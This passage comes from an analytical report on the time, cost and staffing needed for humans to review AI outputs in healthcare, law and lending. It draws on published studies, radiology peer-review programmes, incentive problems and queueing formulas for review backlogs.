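| DAX, 99 clinicians | Matched colleagues | From 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient |
| Abridge, 332 physicians | Before and after | From 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note |
| AI scribe pilot, 2024 | Control group | 1.8 minutes less per appointment |
| Emergency department, 100 clinicians | Visits with and without the AI | 73 seconds less on shift, 9 seconds more afterwards |
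| Five institutions, 8,581 clinicians | Adopters and non-adopters | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours |

For a doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours, 16 minutes is 48 seconds a visit. In the DAX study, after-hours work in the record system increased, so some of the work that seemed to be saved may have moved to the evening.

Saving a minute per note is still useful to a doctor who writes 20 notes a day. The remaining time, a little over four minutes per note in the first two studies, includes reading the draft, fixing it and typing whatever the AI missed. None of these five comparisons shows how much of that time is spent checking.

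Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated the time spent reading and editing 248 AI-drafted notes at a Melbourne hospital. They counted the words in each draft and final note, then applied ordinary reading and typing speeds. By their estimate, reading took 3.1 hours in total (about 45 seconds per note), editing took 6.5 hours (about 95 seconds per note), and waiting for the software took 0.7 hours. Typing the final notes from scratch would have taken 17.4 hours, or just over four minutes per note.

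The estimate probably makes the software look better than it is, and the paper lists the software's supplier among its affiliations. The estimate assumes that doctors read a draft at 238 words a minute, the pace of an adult reading for meaning, and never stop to compare it with the conversation or the record. A doctor reading this way can catch errors by remembering the visit but can't confirm a drug dose they have forgotten.

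Recording the result of a check takes extra time. In a pilot at UC Davis, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with AI help and agreed to rate some of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that filling in the rating form took a median of 38 seconds. Doing this for every note would have taken about 80 hours, on top of the time spent reading them. The physicians rated 356 notes, under 5% of the total, and most physicians rated fewer than the 20 requested despite repeated reminders.

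Reviewers also differ widely in how much they edit. Doctors at UC Davis changed 9% of the words in the median note, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. A department that staffs for the typical doctor may badly underestimate the time its heaviest editors need.

### Checking against the record takes much longer

Comparing a document with its sources takes a reviewer minutes, even when the document is short. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read medical source texts and AI summaries of them, marked important sentences that the summaries had left out, and edited the result. Reviews averaged 11.4 minutes with software that pointed out possible omissions and 11.3 minutes without it. The clinicians were co-authors working on test material, and three people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the software on review time.

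An 11.4-minute review costs about $31 at $164 an hour, more than four times as much as the 153-second patient message. It is also closer to what people imagine when a hospital promises that a doctor checks the AI's work.

Better links to the evidence may help. Scout, a tool built at Duke Health, searches a patient's record, answers questions about it, and links each claim to the passage it came from. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff ten cases each, five with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. The tasks were realistic paperwork, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion by specialists. For the Scout cases, participants were instructed to verify their work.

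The average time fell 38%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. The shorter time includes typing the request and waiting for the answer. Senior physicians who didn't know which tool had produced each result found the Scout work at least as accurate and complete. This is the strongest evidence in medicine that AI can save time even when someone checks its work, although Duke was testing its own tool.

The researchers did not time the checking separately, and some of it may have been cursory. When they examined five Scout answers in detail, they found 187 claims, or about 37 per answer. Opening the source for each claim and reading it for ten seconds would take more than six minutes, longer than the average Scout task. If the trial answers were of similar length, the participants must have checked very quickly or checked only some of the claims. They rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout,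 perhaps because they felt less sure of an answer they had not assembled themselves.

Time per item also limits how much expert review researchers can afford. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-treatment decisions and graded the answers with a program. They wanted oncologists to check the grades, but at roughly two minutes per item, a full review would have taken 67 hours and cost about $11,000 for each oncologist, at $164 an hour. They sampled 225 items instead. Two oncologists reviewed 125 each, with 25 in common to see how often they agreed. At the same pace, those 250 readings would take a little over eight hours in total and cost less than $1,400.

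Two minutes is an estimate, and it is low for clinical work. The oncologists had the correct guideline answer in front of them and only had to decide whether the program had graded the model fairly. Deciding whether a treatment plan suits a real patient, without an answer key, would take longer.

### Reviewing a whole consultation

Review can save more time when the AI does more of the job, because a person would otherwise have to do that work. Google's g-AMIE interviews a patient by text, writes up the case, and drafts a message with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor must approve any individual medical advice before g-AMIE can give it to the patient. The doctor sees the full conversation beside the write-up, edits whatever seems wrong, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

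Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the cases without knowing whether the AI or a human clinician had interviewed the patient. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a human clinician's case, probably because the AI wrote longer notes.

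The 40% saving in doctor time comes from comparing two separate studies, and it leaves out follow-up consultations. The reviewing doctors declined to send the AI's message in 6.7% of cases. If each of those patients then needs a full consultation, total doctor time rises from 60% to about 67% of the original, and the saving falls to about 33%. The saving also counts only if the reviews are good enough, and the doctors' edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses.

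Visits can take longer when clinicians do all the work themselves and an AI comments on it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians in Kenya used a tool that reviewed their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Median clinician time per visit was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. The gap grew with the number of warnings, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to them. The clinicians thought the tool improved care, but a clinic would still have to staff the extra time.

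### Legal documents

The most detailed public cost figure for law predates language models. When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded internal documents, and 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million of them. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) puts the cost at about $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document. The lawyers mainly had to decide whether each document was relevant and whether it was confidential legal advice, which is easier than checking an AI's analysis of a contract.

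The best-known times for contract review come from companies that sell software for it. LawGeex (2018) asked 20 lawyers to find problems in five non-disclosure agreements, which are short and fairly standard. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average for all five, or about 18 minutes each, while the company's software took 26 seconds for the set. *Better Call GPT* (2024), a paper by researchers at Onit, another legal software company, found that junior lawyers took a little under an hour per procurement contract.

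Both companies compared a lawyer working alone with software working alone. Neither measured how long a lawyer takes to check the software's work, which is what a law firm needs to know. If the lawyer has to read the whole agreement before signing off, the review still takes most of the 18 minutes.

Independent studies have timed people using AI on legal tasks, but like the Scout trial, they measured the whole job rather than the review alone. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 law students writing tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 cut the time for drafting a contract by about a third and for a client memo by about an eighth. Students have less to lose from a mistake than a lawyer who signs the document, so they may have checked less.

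The cost of reviewing a court filing is easier to estimate because the reviewer can count the citations. If finding a case and reading the cited passage takes three minutes, a brief with 30 citations takes an hour and a half to check, which costs $156 at $104 an hour. Paying for that check is better than having to apologize to a bankruptcy judge for errors, but a lawyer finishing a brief at 11 p.m. on the day it is due may not have the time.

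### Loan files, referrals and financial-crime alerts

Banks already use software to flag unusual transactions that may involve financial crime, and analysts decide which alerts deserve an investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. They spent about $2.4 billion on financial crime compliance as a whole.

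Dividing the budget by the number of alerts gives an upper limit of $150 per alert, because the budget also covered identity checks, sanctions screening, report writing and software. The Institute was also arguing for lighter rules, so it had a reason to estimate costs on the high side. At $55 an hour for an analyst, and assuming 20 minutes for a typical alert, a review would cost about $18.

Independent timings of loan-file reviews and underwriting referrals are scarce. Most available figures come from vendors, who tend to advertise how much faster a decision becomes rather than how long the underwriter spends checking it. A lender or insurer would get better figures by timing its own staff.

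A rough estimate of review time is enough to compare policies. A lender that closes 600 home loans a month and sells them to Fannie Mae must check 60 before paying out. If each check takes two hours at $55 an hour, the lender spends $110 per checked loan, or $6,600 a month. That averages $11 per loan closed, compared with $110 if the lender checked every loan.

### One example from each profession

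The table applies the formula to a drafted reply to a patient, an AI review of a short contract, and an insurance application that software has referred to an underwriter. Reading and correction times for the patient message come from the Dutch hospital, and the contract's reading time comes from LawGeex. The other times are assumptions. The second reviewer checks one contract in ten and one referral in five, but no patient messages. For each item checked, the second reviewer spends as long on reading and context as the first reviewer.

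| | Patient message | Short contract | Insurance referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Doctor | Lawyer | Underwriter |
| Cost per hour | $164 | $104 | $55 |
| Reading | 0.9 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Context | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Correction, averaged over all cases | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Second review, averaged over all cases | None | 2.3 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
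| Total time | 3.1 minutes | 27.3 minutes | 22.6 minutes |
| **Cost per case** | **$8.47** | **$47.32** | **$20.72** |

The doctor costs the most per hour, but the doctor's review costs the least per case because the message is short. Extra time also raises the cost of a short review by a larger percentage. If a doctor answers messages between patients and needs three minutes to get back into each one, the cost per message rises from $8.47 to about $14. An extra two minutes on the contract would add only about 8% to its cost.

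The doctor had to answer the patient anyway, so most of the $8.47 would have been spent without AI. The extra cost of using AI is the cost of review minus the cost of the work it replaces, which is close to zero for the patient message. For an output that nobody would have produced by hand, such as an unrequested warning, the whole cost of review is extra.

### Why a better AI may not shorten the review

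In the formula, the AI's error rate directly affects only the correction term. In the earlier $15.75 example, one case in five needed correcting. If a better model cuts that by 90%, to one in fifty, the cost falls by only 11%, to $13.95, because the reviewer still has to open and read every case to find the errors.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a tool that drafts reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses are following their treatment. Charts beside the text let doctors check each statement quickly. In a small pilot, three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. Writing such a report by hand usually takes them 15 minutes or more.

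The physicians nevertheless reported no real time saving. Their average score was 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant the same effort as writing by hand and higher scores meant less. One of them consistently rated the tool as slower. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox" because doctors are liable for the whole report and so check all of it, however good the draft is. The researchers add that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI, which makes it riskier for a doctor to trust a draft.

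The pilot is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Nobody timed the physicians, the drafts came from a small model, and more than half the cases were urgent, which any doctor would read closely. The Scout trial found a large time saving among people who also had to verify their work. But Scout did a long search through the record for its users, whereas the physicians in the pilot still felt they had to go through everything.

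Liability doesn't guarantee careful checking. The lawyers who filed invented citations were fully responsible for them, and Cigna's doctors signed denials after about a second. A more reliable AI may well reduce the time reviewers spend, because they stop expecting to find errors, but it does much less to reduce the time they would need to find the errors that remain. A manager therefore can't tell from falling review times alone whether the drafts have become easier to check or the staff have stopped checking.

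As the AI improves, each error caught also becomes more expensive:

**cost per error caught = cost per case ÷ (error rate × detection rate)**

If a review costs $12.50 and the reviewer notices every error, each error caught costs $125 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and $1,250 when it is wrong in 1%. If the reviewer notices only half the errors, both figures double. It is well worth paying $2,500 to stop a fatal drug error, but not to fix a clumsy sentence.

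Longer outputs can increase review time even when they are accurate. AI drafts made replies longer in San Diego, and doctors probably took longer over g-AMIE's notes because the notes were long. A developer could save reviewers some time just by making the software write less.

Larger savings would require the reviewer to read only part of the output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest software that marks the uncertain parts of its output, so that doctors can concentrate on those, along with changes to liability and insurance rules. Without the legal changes, a doctor who skips an unmarked paragraph is still responsible if it is wrong. The bar association's opinion on contract summaries already gives American lawyers limited permission to review only part of the output.

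## Who does the reviewing, and where do their hours come from?

A doctor may spend three minutes reviewing a message, and a lawyer 27 minutes reviewing a short contract. Organisations find this time in seven main ways, and many combine several.

| Arrangement | Source of the hours | Delay | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's user checks | The user's ordinary day, or evening | Only the check itself | The user wants to be finished |
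| Colleagues take turns | A few minutes of each colleague's day | Until the colleague has a gap | Reluctance to criticise a colleague |
| Staff get protected time | Visits or client work given up | Until the next session | The department loses income |
| A dedicated team reviews | New salaries | Hours to months | The employer may pay for what the team finds |
| Outside experts review | A fee per case or per hour | Sending files out and back | Per-case pay rewards speed |
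| Volunteers review | Spare time | Unpredictable | Enthusiasts are more likely to sign up |
| Juniors check first, seniors take hard cases | Cheaper hours, plus some senior ones | Hard cases wait twice | Juniors may not want to bother a senior |

### The person who uses the AI

The person who asked for the output does most of the reviewing. The doctor reads the drafted message before sending it, and the lawyer reads the brief before signing it. The organisation does not hire anyone, and the case does not have to wait for a second person. The time comes from working longer days or seeing fewer patients, so it rarely appears in the software budget.

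Each user also sees only their own cases. If 40 doctors each correct the same wrong dose once a month, none of them knows that the software makes that error 40 times a month. Someone has to collect the corrections, which is extra work. In the UC Davis note-writing pilot, most of the volunteer physicians rated fewer drafts than they had agreed to. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has also used volunteers. They cost little, but an organisation can't require them to finish.

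*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, says a nominal human in the loop is insufficient when clinicians lack time to question outputs or receive too many of them. Doctors' representatives have begun to argue that institutions should share the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an American Medical Association issue brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The medical boards' policy, by contrast, puts the duty on the physician. The association can't enforce its division, and its members would benefit from it.

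### Who loses money when a professional reviews

Many American doctors earn part of their pay according to how many patients they see or procedures they do. Suppose a doctor earns $60 a visit and sees 20 patients in eight hours. Spending half an hour a day reviewing AI outputs for the department would displace 1.25 visits and lose the doctor $75 a day, or $16,500 over 220 working days. To avoid the loss, the doctor can review in the evening, review faster or not review at all. A manager who looks only at the number of visits can't tell which of these happened.

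Lawyers are in a better position, at least when they charge by the hour. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool that drafts a pleading. The lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. At $400 an hour, a 90-minute citation check brings in $600, so a firm that skips it loses that revenue as well as a safeguard against errors.

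That incentive disappears if the client has agreed a fixed fee, or if the partner expects the client to dispute the bill and writes the time off, because the check then brings in no extra money. It also disappears for work that isn't for a client, such as testing a tool before the firm adopts it. An associate with a target of 1,900 billable hours who spends 100 hours on such testing still has to bill 1,900. A firm can fix this by counting those hours towards the target. In 2025 Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, began letting first-year lawyers meet about a fifth of their 1,900-hour target by learning about and experimenting with AI. This credit is for training, but the same arrangement would work for review.

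Underwriters and loan officers have a similar incentive to work quickly when their bonuses depend on volume. An underwriter who stops to investigate an AI's reading of a bank statement closes fewer files that week, and the loss from a bad loan may not appear for years.

### Radiologists checking one another

Radiology has the longest record of asking specialists to fit review into their ordinary work. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has run a programme called RADPEER since 2003. Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, and in RADPEER they also score the earlier report, which a colleague often wrote. On the current scale, 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an error that a radiologist should avoid most of the time. The old scale also had a 4 for the plainest errors. The review is retrospective, since the earlier report took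 effect long ago.

The sample of cases reviewed can be small. ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* sets no minimum number of reviews per physician. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists sets a goal of 5% of studies, according to *Quality Assurance of a Cross-Border and Sub-Specialized Teleradiology Service*. Practices also choose the cases differently. According to Diagnostic Imaging, which describes two Pennsylvania practices, radiologists at Chambersburg Imaging Associates pick the cases themselves, while Hershey Medical Center uses software to pick them at random.

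The time looks small too. A chest-imaging study, *peer review*, estimated about one minute per case. At that rate, a radiologist who reviewed four cases a day would spend about 15 hours a year on them, worth roughly $2,400 at the $164 an hour used earlier for a physician. Reading every case twice would take far more time. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate of more than 60 hours a year to review 5% of just five types of examination, which implies over 1,200 hours to review every examination of those types.

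Radiologists nevertheless skip many of these one-minute reviews. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) followed ten radiologists at a busy outpatient practice in Edmonton, Canada. Software chose cases at random while the radiologists worked and assigned each radiologist four to ten reviews per full day. They completed 1,705 of the 2,241 assigned reviews, or 76%. Three radiologists completed all or more than 90% of their reviews, while the one with the lowest completion rate did 26% and accounted for 40% of all the skipped cases.

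Workload alone doesn't explain the difference, because the radiologist with the most assigned reviews, 529, completed 91% of them. Timing seems to have mattered more. Radiologists could postpone a review, but of the reviews they completed, they finished 94% within 15 minutes of assignment. They later completed only about one in six of the roughly 640 reviews still unfinished at that point. If a hospital lets doctors postpone AI reviews, most of the postponed ones will probably never be done.

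With random assignment, a department can at least see which reviews are missing. O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that in the ordinary RADPEER process, radiologists tend to skip prior cases when time is short, probably the most complex ones. The remaining sample then makes the department look more accurate than it is.

How often reviews find errors varies a great deal. In the chest-imaging study, 9,441 reviews over six years found 244 errors graded 3 or 4. That is one for every 39 reviews, so each error took about 39 minutes to find and cost about $105. In Edmonton, 1,705 reviews found ten. At the same one minute per review, each of those took nearly three hours and cost about $470. The scores alone don't show whether the Edmonton radiologists made fewer mistakes, read easier scans, or graded one another more gently.

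### Why colleagues report so few errors

There is good reason to suspect that reviewers grade leniently. Radiology Business describes a survey of more than 300 practices by the ACR committee that oversees RADPEER. In it, 31% of respondents said their practice under-reported significant errors, while 44% said it did not. About half feared grades from their peers, 35% found it awkward to evaluate senior colleagues, and 56% worried that lawyers could obtain the scores for use in a malpractice case. RADPEER reviews are not blind, so junior doctors may know they are scoring the head of their department.

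Practices that didn't use RADPEER routinely most often gave lack of time as the reason (53%). At about a minute per case, a few reviews a day take little time, so these practices probably also objected to the interruptions and forms. They may also have seen little use in the reviews. Nearly everyone who used RADPEER did so to satisfy accreditation requirements, and *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* notes that this kind of scoring very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist.

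Reviewing AI can be awkward in the same way as reviewing a colleague, because retrospective review usually looks at notes or messages that a doctor has already signed. An error in the note is then also an error that the doctor let through. A reviewer who would hesitate to mark down the head of the department on a scan has the same reason to hesitate over the head's AI-written notes. A draft that nobody has approved yet avoids this problem, since the software has no feelings to hurt and no power over anyone's promotion.

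Many departments have responded by moving to "peer learning", in which radiologists submit instructive cases for group discussion and nobody calculates individual error rates. The Einstein Healthcare Network in Philadelphia made the change at the start of 2019. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports that peer learning produced 416 cases in a year, after a year of score-based review had produced five significant discrepancies.

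The increase from five cases to 416 is partly due to a broader count. The new total includes 146 "great calls", where a radiologist praised a colleague's skilful reading. The other 270 include minor problems, whereas the old count covered only significant ones. Even so, the radiologists were clearly more willing to report. The department chair had promised not to use the cases for performance review, and speakers at the discussion meetings presented them anonymously.

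In return, the department gave up using these cases to measure how often it is wrong, because radiologists submit a case when they notice something interesting. A hospital that wants both candid reports of AI errors and an accurate error rate would need two separate processes, with different people or at least different promises to the participants.

Peer learning also takes more time than the reviews alone. Einstein required two reviews a month from each radiologist. Its figures imply 25 radiologists, so they would do 600 reviews a year, or ten hours' work at a minute each. The department also doubled its conferences to four a year, and these often ran past their one-hour slot. If all 25 radiologists attended, the conferences took at least 100 hours of their combined time, ten times as much as the reviews. The average radiologist logged fewer than 17 cases in the year instead of the required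 24, so either some missed the quota or some reviews produced nothing worth recording.

*Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology* (Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues, 2023) reports that 53% of radiologists who answered an ACR survey in early 2022 used peer learning and 29% did not. Only 6% of those surveyed responded, and radiologists with a peer learning programme may have been more likely to reply. The ACR has since announced a successor to RADPEER that combines scoring with peer learning (ACR, *RADPEER*).

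### Protected time

Radiologists in Edmonton skipped reviews because they were in the middle of other work. The obvious remedy is to set aside hours for reviewing. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a similar arrangement in its standard contract for senior hospital doctors in England, which divides the full-time week into ten four-hour blocks. Typically, seven and a half blocks go to patients and two and a half to "supporting professional activities" such as teaching, audit and the doctor's own training.

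The allowance already covers many other tasks, so a hospital that adds AI review without removing anything has not protected any time for it. Giving an American doctor one extra four-hour block a week for 46 weeks would cost about $30,000 at $164 an hour. It would also displace 460 visits if the doctor sees 20 patients a day. The department would lose the income from those visits immediately, while the benefit would come mostly from preventing harm. A manager will be tempted to use the block for visits again when the waiting room is full.

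English hospitals that use AI to draft notes from conversations must also appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. This requirement comes from an NHS safety standard, DCB0160, which NHS guidance from 2025 applies to such software. The standard doesn't set how many hours the officer should have for the job, and one officer may cover every system in the hospital.

### Dedicated teams

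Banks and lenders have gone furthest in making review a separate job. The 19 banks that the Bank Policy Institute surveyed employed more than 14,000 people on financial crime compliance in 2017. The banks had 16 million alerts that year, or about five per employee per working day. Many of these employees did other work, so the analysts who cleared alerts must have handled more. A first analyst usually closes the obvious false alarms and passes the rest to an investigator. Federal rules generally give the bank 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting grounds for a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

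Mortgage lenders that sell to Fannie Mae need quality-control staff who are independent of the people who make the loans. This prevents the worst conflict of interest, in which underwriters review their own files, but the staff's findings can still cost their employer hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a lender discovers a serious defect in a loan it has already sold, it must report the defect, and Fannie Mae may make the lender buy the loan back. The reviews are also slow, because the lender has up to 90 days after the month of closing to finish them.

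A dedicated team makes sense only above a certain volume. In the earlier example, a lender that closed 600 loans a month spent 120 hours checking 60 of them before paying out, which is about 70% of one full-time job. One employee could do it, but the checks would stop when that person was ill or on holiday. A small lender therefore has to train a second person or hire an outside firm.

In medicine, a dedicated review team costs much more. A physician who only reviews costs about $341,000 a year in pay and benefits, and may lose touch with the practice they are supposed to judge because they no longer see patients. Insurers and their suppliers can spread the cost over a huge number of AI outputs. For example, Anterior's small team of clinicians used purpose-built software to review more than 100,000 AI decisions, according to ZenML's *Building Custom AI Review Dashboards for Production LLM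 Monitoring* (2025). Few hospitals have enough AI outputs of one kind to do the same.

### Outside reviewers

An outside expert has no colleague to protect and no patients waiting. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes remote peer review across a network of municipal outpatient hospitals, which lets a radiologist check scans from a distant clinic. The outside expert's fee also shows what the review costs, which is never visible when users check their own drafts.

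Paying by the case creates a new problem, because it rewards reviewers for hurrying. In 2018 The Tennessean investigated doctors who assessed disability claims for the state of Tennessee, which paid most of them a flat fee per file. One doctor reviewed about 9,000 applications in a year, an average of one every 12 minutes, and earned about $420,000. At that fee, about $46 a file, a doctor who spent 24 minutes on each would have earned half as much per hour. The claims didn't involve AI, but a hospital that paid outsiders a flat fee for each AI case would give them the same incentive.

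Law firms usually pay outside reviewers by the hour. They hire contract lawyers through agencies to sort documents in big cases, and some also keep staff attorneys, who are salaried but not in line for partnership. Both cost far less than the firm's other lawyers. David Lola, a contract lawyer who earned $25 an hour sorting documents for the firm Skadden, sued for overtime pay. The employers replied that he was practising law, which would exempt him from overtime.

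In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a federal appeals court let Lola's suit proceed. He alleged that he only applied categories set by others, and the court reasoned that someone doing tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. Anyone who promises that "a lawyer" checks the AI may therefore satisfy the promise on paper with a licensed person who ticks boxes and exercises no legal judgement. The firm also has a financial reason to prefer this arrangement, because a bar association opinion from 2000 allows it to charge clients more for a contract lawyer's work than it pays, as long as the total fee is reasonable.

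Fannie Mae lets lenders hire outside firms for quality control, but the lender must re-examine at least 10% of the firm's reviews each month. A lender that sends out 60 files in a month must re-examine at least six, so it still needs someone on its own staff who knows how to review a loan.

### Juniors first, seniors for hard cases

The last arrangement saves senior hours by letting cheaper staff decide most cases. Insurers do this formally. Each underwriter has written authority up to a certain sum or type of risk and must refer anything beyond it to someone more senior. Law firms do it less formally, with junior lawyers checking the citations and a partner reading the argument. The cost is simple to work out:

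**cost per case = junior's cost + referral share × senior's cost**

Suppose the junior's check costs $10 and the senior's costs $25. If the junior refers one case in five, the average cost is $15 per case, 40% less than sending every case to the senior. If the junior refers three in five, the average is $25, which saves nothing. Juniors tend to refer too many cases when they worry about blame and too few when they worry about looking incompetent.

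The harder problem is that a monetary limit doesn't detect mistakes. An underwriter with authority up to $1 million must refer a straightforward $2 million policy, but can approve a $200,000 one without referring it, even after misreading the medical report. Within the limit, the system depends on juniors recognising hard cases.

Evidence from radiology suggests that junior doctors who screen AI outputs may pass serious errors without referring them to a senior. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* compares trainees' first reports on 1,250 CT scans with the final reports by consultants, the most senior doctors. The two differed in 14% of scans, and the difference was major in 6%, or about 75 scans. The consultants could correct all of these because they reported on every scan. If they had read only the scans trainees referred, they would have missed every error the trainees made with confidence.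 A hospital that uses junior doctors to screen AI outputs could measure how often they miss errors by having a senior doctor re-read some of the cases they passed.

### Who monitors hospital AI, and on what budget?

Besides reviewing single cases, a hospital needs someone to notice if a tool gets worse after launch, and it is often unclear whose job that is. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in which laws exist but hospitals don't always clearly assign the work of monitoring and correcting clinical AI. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes an implementation that added monitoring to the existing management structure instead of setting up a separate one. The paper warns that without organised oversight, responsibility can spread so thinly across departments that users' complaints never reach anyone able to change the software.

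*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The title overstates this finding, because researchers who write up a new tool tend to describe how they built and tested it, and a hospital could have had a monitoring committee that the paper never mentioned. Twelve published projects are also a small and unusual group.

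Evans (2026) examined frameworks for developing and evaluating software that helps clinicians make decisions. None included a role for health professionals in monitoring the software after release, although Evans thinks they could contribute usefully. A hospital that followed these frameworks exactly would have no reason to budget for health professionals' time for this work.

Surveys give a more favourable picture of how often hospitals check their AI. Nong and colleagues, writing in Health Affairs, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. In the 2024 survey, about four in five of the hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. A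 data analyst can do these checks from a database without any doctor reading a case, so the figures are compatible with the review of 12 studies. The figures also don't show how many hours anyone spent on the checks.

Some large academic hospitals have set up formal programmes to review AI. Duke Health runs one in-house that combines evaluation, governance and continuing monitoring (Duke University, 2026). The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) started its programme, IMPACC, with help from a $5 million gift and first tried it on its AI note-writing software. A panel of AI officers, data scientists, clinicians and researchers rated possible measures from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility, and UCSF kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. Smaller groups then worked out which notes to sample and where the data would come from.

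Staffing affects a measure's feasibility score. Counting the minutes doctors spend in the record system takes almost no staff time, because the system logs them. Checking whether the notes are accurate requires a clinician to read them, and a measure that needs too many clinician hours can fail on feasibility however important it is. UCSF's public description doesn't include the number of staff or hours behind its measures. Most hospitals don't have a $5 million gift, and *The wild west of medicine*, which draws on interviews with radiology staff in Britain and the United States, reports that AI governance varied between hospitals partly because their resources did.

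KFF Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, looked at these costs in January 2025 in *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans*. The article described software that prompted doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals to talk with cancer patients about their end-of-life wishes. During the pandemic, the software became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, and probably failed to prompt hundreds of these conversations. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study that found the decline, said many institutions were not routinely monitoring their tools.

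The same article gives one of the few published figures for the work involved. Nigam Shah of Stanford said auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. At $164 an hour, the labour would cost less than $19,000, and one person working full time could do it in three weeks. The audit presumably took most of a year because the staff had other jobs.

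## What happens to the queue when reviewers' main work comes first?

A five-minute review can take days to come back if the reviewer is busy with patients, clients or borrowers. The delay depends more on how much spare time the organisation has for reviews than on how long the review itself takes. According to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, delays grow quickly as that spare time runs out.

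### Why a nearly full schedule causes long delays

The arrival rate is the number of cases that join the review queue each day. The service rate is the number a reviewer could finish in a day if there were always another case waiting. Together they give utilisation:

**utilisation = arrival rate ÷ service rate**

With a single reviewer, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is:

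**average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)**

This result assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the reviewer is always available, takes cases in order of arrival, and never drops one. The formula gives a long-run average and works only when the average rate at which cases arrive is lower than the rate at which the reviewer can complete them. Otherwise the queue keeps growing.

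A doctor who has two review hours a day and needs five minutes per case has a service rate of 24 cases a day. If 18 cases arrive daily, the average time a case spends in the system is 1 ÷ (24 − 18), or a sixth of a day. If 23 arrive, it is a full day. The table converts these times into hours by assuming that the doctor spreads the reviewing evenly over an eight-hour working day. The average number of cases in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time, a result known as Little's law.

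| Cases arriving per day | Utilisation | Average time until review is finished | Average cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 75% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 3 |
| 21 | 88% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 7 |
| 23 | 96% | 8 hours | 23 |
| 24 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Increasing arrivals from 18 cases a day to 23 adds 28% to the work but makes the delay six times as long. When the doctor runs out of cases on a quiet morning, the spare time can't be used for cases that arrive later. When several cases arrive together, the doctor needs spare time later to clear the backlog. There is room for six extra cases a day when 18 arrive, but only one when 23 do.

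Some cases also wait much longer than the average. In the queue with 23 arrivals, 37% of cases take more than a day and 5% take more than three days. With 18 arrivals, only about one case in 400 takes more than a day.

The same spare capacity determines how long the doctor needs to catch up after an absence:

**days to recover = backlog ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)**

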